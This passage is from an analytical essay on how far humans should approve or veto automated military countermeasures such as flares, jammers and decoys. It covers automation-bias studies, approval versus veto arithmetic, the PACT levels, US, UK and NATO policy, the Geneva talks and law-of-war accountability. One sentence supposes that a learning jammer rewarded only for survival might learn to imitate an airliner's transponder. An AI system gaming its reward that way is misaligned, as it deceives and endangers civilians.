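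Knowledge of the technology also matters. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some could change their answer after receiving a suggestion from a human analyst or an artificial intelligence. People with the least experience of artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If crews resemble the public in this, a short introductory course could make them more trusting than no course. But the participants were at home and not under attack, and they did not use the system for months as a crew does.

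More recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare decisions with known diagnoses. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors advice from a language model and planted errors in the advice to half of them. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85% with sound advice and 73% with flawed advice. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, including how to judge its output critically, so such training did not remove automation bias.

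Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors' skills declined after Polish clinics began using software to point out growths in the bowel. Before the software was introduced, experienced doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4% of patients. A few months afterwards, the rate in examinations without the software was 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. If the software caused most of it, a skill can decline noticeably in the length of one naval deployment.

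Few published experiments have tested electronic warfare operators. Dyess analysed the AN/SLQ-32 operator's tasks in 1992 but did not study how people supervise an automated suite. Armed forces may hold classified results. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems more generally, most of which took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real settings. Failures are also far more frequent in laboratories than in real use, because a fault that occurs once a year would almost never appear in an hour-long experiment. The detection rates above may therefore be too high for a crew that has never seen its suite fail.

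### What the US Army concluded about Patriot

Hawley and colleagues wrote their review for the US Army Research Laboratory after the Patriot shootings of 2003. It surveys earlier research and reports no new experiment, but they had also observed how the Army trained its air defence crews.

They trace part of the problem to how engineers divide the work. An early rule, proposed by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951, was to assign each task to whichever did it better, a person or a machine. As machines improved, designers tended to automate whatever they could and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks may be too much work or too little, or may make so little sense as a job that the operator never forms a mental model of how the system turns its inputs into actions. Someone who only silences alarms, reloads chaff and types log entries has plenty to do but learns almost nothing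 about how the suite identifies a radar, yet designers count on this person to take over when the suite fails.

Hawley and colleagues add that automation can weaken a team as well as an individual. Crew members who seldom need to talk to each other get out of practice, and may be unable to coordinate when the automation fails. This is a particular concern on ships, where the electronic warfare operator, the supervisor and the tactical action officer each have part of the information.

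The review concludes that good supervision seems to require a skilled operator who interacts with the system almost continuously. This conflicts with the purpose of automating, which is often to free the operator from doing so. The Army's researchers see more expertise as one way to reduce the conflict. Experts can follow a situation with less effort than novices and recover their grasp of it faster after an interruption, so they don't need to be as closely involved constantly.

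### Approval compared with a veto

Human-factors researchers call approval "management by consent" and a veto "management by exception". Cowen and Williams, who work for a human-factors contractor, prefer consent unless almost no time remains, because it forces the operator to stay engaged. Their essay offers a reasoned opinion but no data.

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002), twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones by hand, by approving the computer's proposals, or by letting the computer act unless they vetoed a proposal. For half of the participants, 5% of the computer's advice was wrong. Approval had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and the veto, although the effects on workload, trust and situation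 awareness depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice. The experiment supports Cowen and Williams, but it was small and did not require anyone to approve a proposal within 3 seconds.

People also miss errors when automation needs their approval to act. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, had 30 airline pilots fly eight simulated descents. In each, either the instructions from air traffic control conflicted with each other or the aircraft's automation was about to carry them out wrongly. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss an error when the automation did more than they expected. A pilot who approves a sensible release of flares may overlook that the suite is about to start jamming as well.

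Approval can become a reflex too. If 99 of 100 requests are correct, the quickest way to handle them is to approve them all, and no one could tell from the system's records that the operator has stopped thinking. Cowen and Williams propose that the display set out the steps of each decision and make the operator question them. That should help when planning which ships will carry decoys, but the operator doesn't have time for it during an attack.

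Operators in the 2009 simulation had less time to veto a response than to approve one, but where attention is concerned, the main difference between the two arrangements is what happens when the operator does nothing. The earlier rule can be extended to compare them. A hit counts as a loss of 1,000 and a prompt response cuts the chance of one by 0.9, so failing to approve a response to a real missile adds an expected loss of 900. Failing to veto a response to a false alarm adds a loss of C. Suppose half of all alarms are false, and an operator who acts at all acts correctly and in time. If the operator fails to act equally often under both arrangements, the veto is better whenever C is below 900, however inattentive the operator is.

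But people probably pay less attention when the system doesn't need them. Suppose the operator fails to act on 5% of alarms when approval is required and on 30% when there is only a veto. The expected losses per alarm are then

approval: 0.5 × 0.05 × 900 = 22.5

veto: 0.5 × 0.30 × C = 0.15C

The veto is now better only if C is below 150. For a flare with a C of 1, the veto's expected loss is 0.15, so it is much safer than approval even when the operator badly neglects it. For jamming that might blind a friendly aircraft, with a C of 400, the veto's expected loss is 60 and approval is better. Complacency therefore changes which arrangement is better only for responses with a middling C, between 150 and 900 in this example.

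The percentages are invented, and no experiment has measured them for electronic warfare. A navy could estimate them in a simulator by presenting the same alarms to two groups of operators, one that must approve each response and one that can only veto it. The test would need to run long enough for the operators to get bored.

### A contract between the pilot and the computer

Approval and veto can be set for individual tasks instead of the whole suite. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, describes a British system from 2002 called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), in which a fighter pilot chooses an arrangement for each task. These choices are in effect a set of contracts that define what the computer may do and when. PACT reduces the ten-level scale of Parasuraman and colleagues to six levels, four of which take their names from the army's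 terms for one unit supporting another.

| PACT level | What the computer may do | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | Nothing | Performs the task |
| 1, At Call | Advise if the pilot asks | Decides whether to ask, then acts |
| 2, Advisory | Advise | Accepts or ignores the advice, then acts |
| 3, In Support | Advise, and act if the pilot authorises it | Approves or refuses |
| 4, Direct Support | Advise, and act unless the pilot revokes it | May veto |
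| 5, Automatic | Act | May interrupt |

A pilot can set the levels as standing preferences, while planning a flight, or during the flight by voice, touch screen or a switch on the controls. The pilot can also agree to rules that let the computer change a level itself. In one example, chaff starts at level 5, but the computer may drop it to level 4 if less than 30% of the stock remains. The pilot then has a chance to stop a release, but the computer goes ahead if the pilot does nothing. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a needless release does more harm as the stock runs down. The contract for chaff also permits levels 2 and 0, but the computer can't switch to 3 or 1 because the pilot hasn't agreed to them.

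Taylor and colleagues illustrate the system with a story about a lone fighter leaving its target at low level. After a radar warning, the computer proposes jamming and waits for authorisation, suggests a turn for the pilot to fly, and prepares the chaff. Nine seconds after the warning, the chaff has failed, and the pilot looks down to restart its power supply. A missile is now approaching. The computer releases flares without waiting for authorisation, infers from the pilot's gaze that he hasn't noticed the missile, and repeats the warning until he acknowledges it. It then begins an automatic evasive turn, which he interrupts about five seconds before impact to fly his own.

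The story shows why one mode for the whole suite is too crude. The computer releases flares because they are cheap and needed urgently, but the pilot has more say over turns because a turn might take the aircraft into a hillside. Approving proposals can also demand a lot of a pilot, who here has to deal with several in nine seconds while flying close to the ground.

The demonstration of PACT for the Ministry of Defence in March 2001 is weak evidence that the system works. A test pilot flew the countermeasures part repeatedly, and Taylor and colleagues call the demonstration successful. But he was the only pilot, the scenario was scripted, and nobody flew it with a different arrangement for comparison. The demonstration could show that the parts worked together, but not that PACT protects an aircraft better than a dispenser with three modes.

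Pilots may also find it difficult to keep track of the contracts. In the story, the computer releases flares at level 5, but a later passage says the plan for the flight home had set them at level 3. A rule may have changed the level in between, or one number may be a misprint. If a careful reader can't tell which, a pilot under fire may not know what level the flares are set to either.

### Should authority shift with workload?

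Taylor and colleagues also propose that the computer take on more when the pilot is struggling. Sensors would record the pilot's brain activity, heartbeat, breathing and gaze, and software would combine these with the state of the aircraft and the mission plan to estimate how well the pilot was coping. Later in their story, a missile damages the aircraft and the pilot becomes stressed. He also becomes disoriented, a complication they added after the demonstration. The computer raises the automation of jamming and flares from level 3 to 4, so it no longer waits for him before using them. Because fuel is short, it lowers the automation of evasive turns from level 3 to 2. The pilot had agreed to these changes before take-off.

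Changing the automation level separately for each function is sensible, because an overloaded pilot may need help with flares, while a computer that uses up scarce fuel could cause the loss of the aircraft. But the pilot then asks why the levels have changed, and the computer replies "Reduced pilot capacity". This exchange takes up his attention just when the computer has assessed that he has little left.

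The monitor can misjudge the pilot's state. Suppose a pilot is unable to cope on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor detects this but also raises a false alarm on one flight in 100. About ten of every 11 takeovers would then be unnecessary. Unnecessary takeovers are tolerable at level 4, because a healthy pilot can revoke the action, but much less so if the computer locks the pilot out. Pilots consulted about an earlier "safety net" that would temporarily override them accepted it only guardedly, and Taylor and colleagues admit that overriding the pilot "proved hard to sell".

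Monitoring is also least informative when the pilot is calmly mistaken. According to Taylor and colleagues, the most dangerous kind of disorientation is the one the pilot hasn't noticed. It produces only weak signs in the pilot's body and behaviour, so the computer would have to infer it mainly from the aircraft's movements. A complacent operator is similarly hard to detect because his heartbeat is steady and his workload is low, and a system that helps only people under stress would not help him.

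To counter complacency, the computer should sometimes hand control back to the person. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator while automation monitored the engines, and at first they noticed few of the automation's failures. Halfway through the second session, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes and then handed it back. This group then detected significantly more failures than participants whose engine task stayed automated throughout.

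A ship on patrol could easily copy this. The operator might identify signals by hand for ten minutes in every hour, with the computer's labels hidden, while the automatic defences stayed ready. The operator would keep some skill and learn which signals are normal in that stretch of sea. A helicopter crew could do something similar in a simulator, but could hardly do so over hostile ground.

When authority shifts between people and computers, people can lose track of who is in charge. The Patriot crew changed the division of work by accident when it made its launchers ready without realising that the system would then fire. Hawley and colleagues recommend that a system always make clear whether the person or the computer is responsible for an action. They also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's warning that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too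 late to recover. Cowen and Williams describe an unmanned boat that holds its position by speeding up its engine when seaweed fouls the propeller. The boat seems fine until the engine reaches full power. A jammer that raises its power as a component fails could hide the fault from its operator in the same way, unless the display showed how much power the jammer was using.

### Letting the operator help to write the rules

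Cook and colleagues proposed deciding much of this before the mission. Their 2002 paper includes a table that uses a few distinctions to match policies to situations. The last column below was added to their table because notifying an operator doesn't specify what the system should do if nobody answers.

| Situation | Policy of Cook and colleagues | Sensible default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
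| Sudden low-level threat | Respond automatically | None needed |
| Threat that leaves time to think | Notify the operator | Release a cheap countermeasure, but hold back a dangerous one |
| Friendly and hostile forces use the same types of radar or radio | Notify the operator | Hold back jamming until a second sensor supports the alarm |

The policies fit the arithmetic fairly well. Three seconds is too little time for a helicopter crew to usefully answer a question, but a minute is enough for a ship's crew. When both sides use the same types of radar, their signals look alike in the threat library, so an alarm is more likely to be false and responding is riskier because it may mean jamming an ally. The policies can also conflict. When a signal that could belong to either side appears suddenly at close range, one policy calls for an automatic response and another for notifying the operator.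 Somebody has to decide beforehand which takes priority, and the decision may differ for flares and jamming.

Cook and colleagues warn that operators of automated systems become complacent, but the proposed notification works only if the operator is paying attention when it arrives. Their warning is therefore a reason to rely less on a passive veto and to involve the operator earlier, in deciding when the system should act alone, when it should ask the operator, and what it should do if the operator does not answer.

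An operator who helped set the rules should more easily notice when the suite isn't following them. Hawley and colleagues report a similar argument from earlier researchers, that people are better at judging automation when they understand how it works. PACT applies this by having the pilot choose the levels before take-off. Crews with different rules would also be harder for an enemy to predict.

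However, no experiment described here has tested whether crews become less complacent when they write the rules themselves. They could even become more complacent, if they trust a rule more because it is their own. An experimenter could give some crews a finished set of rules and have others write their own, then compare how many planted errors each group catches.

The drawbacks are easier to foresee. A suite with 12 tasks and three situations for each has 36 settings. Choosing them at a minute each would add 36 minutes to planning, when the crew also has to study the route, the weather and the enemy. Most crews would soon accept the defaults, so unthinking approval would still happen, but in the briefing room instead of the cockpit. It would be more practical for specialists to propose the settings and for the crew to review only the few that depend on details of that day's mission, such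 as whether friendly aircraft will be near the landing site.

Crews also shouldn't choose every rule themselves. If two aircraft in a formation set their jammers differently, the pilots may not know what each other's jammers will do. The formation commander would have to set the rules that affect other people, such as protected frequencies, and let each crew decide what mainly affects its own aircraft, such as how to ration flares.

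Setting rules well requires more knowledge than pressing a button. According to Hawley and colleagues, good training for complex decisions teaches facts about the system and its rules, the tactical skill to decide what to do, and the procedures for doing it. They observed that Patriot crews learned the facts in the classroom and the procedures in the simulator, but got little practice in deciding what to do. Official inquiries into the 2003 shootings had criticised the same crews' training for its emphasis on "rote drills". An operator with that background could follow rules but would struggle to write them, or to recognise a situation they didn't cover.

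Hawley and colleagues recommend realistic scenarios, a thorough review after each exercise, and enough time to develop expertise. Trainees should also see the automation fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked the computer's later advice more thoroughly, though not completely. A dispenser simulator could give trainees similar experience by occasionally misidentifying a radar or missing a launch.

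The adaptive software behind cognitive electronic warfare might also help here. The title of the IEEE AESS lecture describes it as a training aid, and a simulated radar that changes its behaviour in response to jamming would be harder to beat by rote. But instructors can simulate only the faults they know about, and a new fault may look different. Bainbridge also worried about where future operators would learn the underlying work. The first supervisors of automated systems had usually done the job by hand and could tell when a result looked wrong. A recruit who joins a ship today may never have identified a radar without a computer's label. Unless the navy sets aside time for that practice, the recruit will not have been taught the knowledge needed to use the veto.

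## What do law and policy require of human judgement?

No general rule in force appears to require a person to approve each flare, decoy or burst of jamming, although a navy might have a legal duty to give its operators a veto, even if it has not taught them enough to use it. Governments mostly require judgement earlier, from the people who design a system, test it, set its limits and switch it on.

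### The American directive

Some of the most detailed public rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), but they may soon be out of date. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 text remains the safest guide to American policy.

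An update could widen the rules. Tan (2026) complained in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS wants the definition to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That definition might also cover the controller of a defensive aids suite, which does similar work for flares and jammers. The president's memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it. A learning jammer would not fit that policy well, because its crew often can't tell whether the jamming worked.

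The 2023 directive requires designers to let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate", and no clause requires the judgement to come at the moment of firing. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the update, said at its release that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

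More specific clauses require a weapon to complete its engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask the operator. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. A dispenser whose semi-automatic mode releases flares without asking, as the Chinook's does under its current programming, would meet this requirement poorly. The Department of Defense also notes that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so officials have to count the harm from holding fire as well as from firing wrongly.

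Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Three exemptions matter for countermeasures. The first covers operator-supervised systems that defend crewed platforms and bases against sudden or massed attacks by engaging materiel (equipment). The second covers operator-supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way. The third covers autonomous systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. Exempt systems skip only the senior review and must still allow human judgement, be tested and undergo legal review.

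The operator of an "operator-supervised" system must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but this does not guarantee a chance to veto the first shot. The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force does not mention a supervising operator.

### Four countermeasures under the directive

The directive applies only to weapon systems, and a lawyer could argue that a flare dispenser isn't one. Even if all four systems below count as weapons, they would probably avoid senior review in these ways.

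| System | Probable exemption | Does it require a supervising operator? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer aimed at a hostile radar | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force | No | Whether jamming stays "non-lethal" if it endangers an airliner |
| Flare dispenser on a crewed helicopter | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, or supervised defence | Only for supervised defence | Whether a burning object is "non-kinetic" |
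| Ship's decoy | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, or supervised defence | Only for supervised defence | Who answers for where the missile goes |
| Automatic gun on a crewed ship | Supervised defence | Yes | Whether an aircraft with people aboard counts as materiel |

For a jammer that learns in flight, testing is a bigger obstacle than approval. A Department of Defense directive requires appropriate testing of changes made after the main operational tests, and the department's testing office can order extra tests for each new operating state. A jammer that invents a response over hostile territory changes its own behaviour before anyone can test the change. Restricting it to responses already tested would largely solve this problem. The directive also requires testers to confirm that they can quickly reprogram a system's algorithms with new data, which suits the established practice of updating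 the library between missions.

The rules do not fully cover the risks from decoys. Senior reviewers must check that a weapon's design accounts for "risks to non-targets", but they never review an exempt decoy. The directive mainly covers force that American systems apply to the wrong person or object. If a decoy diverts an enemy's missile into a tanker, the missile does the damage, and the Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement probably does not cover that.

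A ship's gun fits the exemption for supervised defence as long as somebody is supervising it. USS Stark's gun technician had left his post before the attack. If the gun had been in automatic mode and nobody else could have stopped it, the ship would arguably have been using it outside the exemption, which the directive forbids commanders to do without specific approval. The word "materiel" also gives less protection than it seems to, because the Pentagon's dictionary has long counted aircraft as materiel without addressing aircraft with people inside.

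### From the text to the practice

Written rules are only partial evidence of what programmes do. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the US Congress's audit office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project once it was in use. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles are guidance. But a countermeasure needs monitoring more than most systems do, because the enemy keeps changing the threat.

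American policy also seems to be moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that Bloomberg reviewed an unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode does both, so the official's statement can be true only if the official did not count such older automation as AI.

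Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has shortened the approval process for defences against drones, many of which are jammers. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should complete a weapon's review within ten days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Considering delay is sensible, since people at an unprotected base can be killed while a system awaits approval, but ten days is a short time to assess how a jammer might affect civil aircraft nearby. The memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged.

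### Britain and NATO

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operating limits in advance. An automatic decoy launcher with sensible limits could therefore comply with no one watching it, much as under the American directive. The Ministry may have changed its position since 2022.

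British officials have been less willing than American ones to define their terms. British military doctrine from 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems that can understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no dispenser or gun can do. Under that definition, Britain could say it had no fully autonomous weapons even though its warships carried Phalanx guns. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a workable definition. The American definition, which depends on whether a system selects and engages targets without further human input, is easier to apply to a gun in automatic mode.

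NATO's 2021 strategy on artificial intelligence is more general. The allies agreed to use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", to keep a human clearly responsible, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These principles apply to all AI and don't specify when a person must approve a weapon's action. They may not cover an older dispenser that only looks up threats in a table.

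Each ally also reviews its own weapons and decides how its forces may use them. A multinational group of ships could therefore include one that launches decoys automatically and another whose crew must approve the launch. The group's commander would need to know which ships launch automatically, because a crew that expects a neighbouring ship to wait for approval may be unprepared for its chaff.

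### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

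Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, and that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Such talks would avoid the veto, as earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs did, but the countries with the most advanced automatic defences might then stay out of any resulting treaty.

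A future agreement on autonomous weapons might not affect soft kill much. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the weapons under discussion as lethal systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. A jammer selects targets and, in a sense, engages them, but it is not normally lethal. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those that are unpredictable, and to restrict the rest. A decoy aimed at a missile's seeker doesn't target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons could cover a jammer that learns in flight, if negotiators counted jammers as weapons.

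The convention already affects countermeasures through two older protocols. Its protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions designed primarily to set fire to things or burn people, and excludes those with only incidental incendiary effects. Decoy flares should fall outside this protocol because they are designed to attract missiles. The protocol on blinding lasers bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but allows other lasers to be used against optical equipment. A helicopter crew may therefore point a laser at a missile's seeker, though their forces must take all feasible precautions against blinding anyone. Neither protocol requires a person to approve each use.

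### Jamming, fires and diverted missiles

The general law of war applies with or without a new agreement. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so a weapon isn't exempt just because it protects a ship. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic principles. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires forces to do what is feasible to avoid or reduce that harm.

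A hostile radar is clearly a military target, but a false match in a threat library could lead a ship to jam a fishing boat's radar in fog and cause a collision. Lawyers also disagree about whether jamming is an attack. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), written by experts whom NATO's cyber defence centre convened, notes that lawyers have not traditionally treated radio jamming as an attack. If jamming isn't an attack, proportionality in the strict sense may not apply, but Additional Protocol I still requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations.

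The area at risk can be much larger than the battle. Suppose a ship jams satellite navigation to defeat a nearby drone. Radio signals of this kind travel roughly in straight lines, so the greatest distance in kilometres at which they can reach a receiver is about

4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With the jammer at 30 metres, a boat with a 9-metre mast is out of reach beyond about 35 kilometres, but an airliner at 10,000 metres can be in view from more than 400. Whether the airliner's receiver fails depends on the jammer's power and direction. Airliners have other means of navigation, so the usual result is inconvenience, which proportionality does not count. The risk is higher for an aircraft descending in cloud towards an airport among mountains. Aiming the jammer low, limiting its power and stopping when the drone has gone are all feasible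 precautions, and a machine can apply them without a person's approval.

Flares create a more visible danger. In 2007 a flare from an Air National Guard F-16 on a training flight started a fire that burned about 17,000 acres in New Jersey. In war, saving a helicopter's crew would usually justify the risk of a grass fire, but one doubtful alarm might not justify releasing flares over a crowded refugee camp. A crew with 3 seconds to react can't weigh these risks. The law requires only the precautions that are feasible in the circumstances, so most have to come before take-off, when a planner can choose a route around the camp or restrict automatic release near it.

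A diverted missile is legally the oddest case because the enemy fired it. A defender who confuses the missile's seeker is not, in any ordinary sense, attacking the ship it hits next. The defender must still take constant care to spare civilians and must not use them as shields. A captain who deliberately placed decoys so that missiles would fly on towards a ferry would find that choice very hard to defend. Merchant ships are in danger even without decoys. On the night Hezbollah hit the Israeli corvette Hanit, whose automatic defences were inactive, another Hezbollah missile reportedly struck a merchant ship with an Egyptian crew. A decoy launcher with the positions of nearby civilian ships could at least select a pattern that leads a missile away from them.

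These principles protect civilians but do little to protect a force's own side. A captain weighing proportionality need not count harm to sailors on a nearby friendly frigate. *Atlantic Conveyor* was a lawful target for Argentina because she carried military stores and helicopters, even though many of those aboard were merchant seamen. Proportionality would hardly have kept *Hermes* from firing chaff. Preventing friendly fire depends instead on rules of engagement and coordination.

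The law also forbids some deceptions. Decoys and false radio traffic are lawful ruses, and so was the F-4s' imitation of other American aircraft in Operation Bolo. But the *San Remo Manual* (1994), an influential statement of the law of naval warfare by an international group of experts, prohibits military aircraft from ever posing as civilian ones. A program rewarded only for survival might learn to copy an airliner's transponder signal. Designers would have to prevent this, partly because crews who stopped trusting civilian transponder codes would be more likely to shoot down real airliners.

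### Who answers for a wrong response?

Many people want human control so that somebody is accountable when a weapon kills the wrong person. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. He thought it would be unfair to blame programmers or a commander for a machine's choices that they could not predict or control, and meaningless to punish the machine. Human Rights Watch has made a similar argument based on criminal law, which usually requires intent or at least recklessness. The UN human rights office also raised the issue of accountability before the 2026 conference, according to A News.

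This gap is small for a conventional flare dispenser. Specialists wrote the release program, testers checked it and the crew selected automatic mode. Blame may be hard to divide among them, but the dispenser did what it was set to do. A jammer that generates a new signal and blocks an airliner's receiver is closer to Sparrow's case, because nobody chose that signal. The commander could still be at fault for using such a jammer near an air route, provided somebody had explained the risk.

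Defenders of automatic systems reply that people already exercise judgement when they define narrow targets and set limits in advance. For example, a captain might allow a gun to fire at anything within two miles that approaches the ship below 100 feet at more than 400 knots. In doing so, the captain judges that only a missile will fit that description in that place on that day. The judgement covers a class of objects rather than a single one, but the captain made it and can be held accountable for it.

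This is a good reply if conditions still match those the person had in mind. They did not match for the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado, because nobody had tailored its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles to the war in Iraq. Automatic mode could lapse at the end of each watch unless an officer renewed it. The officer would then have to check whether the earlier judgement still held, and the renewal would record who had accepted the risk and when. The Department of Defense already requires programmes to document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, but that document records a decision about the design, possibly made years before the attack.

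Adding an operator does not necessarily improve accountability. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described how people with little control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails. For example, an inquiry could hold a pilot responsible for a flare release that the pilot had 3 seconds to veto, although the people who set the alarm threshold had far more influence over what happened.

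### Has air defence made human control less meaningful?

Campaigners and diplomats often call for "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of automated air-defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of using such systems have gradually reduced the operator's role in individual targeting decisions, and that armed forces now regard this reduced role as normal. Their evidence includes the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot shootings of 2003. On this view, countries have been setting a standard for human control through the systems they build and use, while their diplomats still debate what it should be.

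Bode and Watts argue that for meaningful control, an operator needs to understand how the system makes decisions, including its known weaknesses, to be sufficiently aware of the situation, and to be able to question the machine rather than trust it too much. Operators of soft-kill systems often fall short on all three. A Chinook pilot may not know what the semi-automatic setting does. A ship's operator usually sees a display that the computer has filled in. A helicopter crew under fire from a kilometre away has no time to question the system. If meaningful control has to be exercised during the attack, many crews have never had it over their countermeasures.

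It doesn't follow that they need it for every flare. Bode and Watts are concerned with weapons that can destroy an airliner, and a needless flare usually does very little harm. Their cases are also mostly disasters, so they can't show how often the same arrangements protected people. The claim about norms is harder to test, because governments may accept automatic defences only because missiles leave no time for anything else, in which case they would have done so without any precedent. If an arrangement spread to tasks where there is more time, that would be one sign of a shifting norm. The American targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed is such a sign, since it envisages AI starting actions under human monitoring in targeting generally, not only in last-second defence.

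Soft kill could contribute to the same drift, because one suite may control both harmless and dangerous responses. Saab has been developing a dispenser that could shoot down rocket-propelled grenades as well as release decoys. A crew used to leaving its flares in automatic might leave that dispenser in automatic too. It would then fire projectiles without anyone's approval near people on the ground, who could include civilians or friendly troops. A separate switch for the projectiles would make the crew decide about them separately, and flares could stay automatic.
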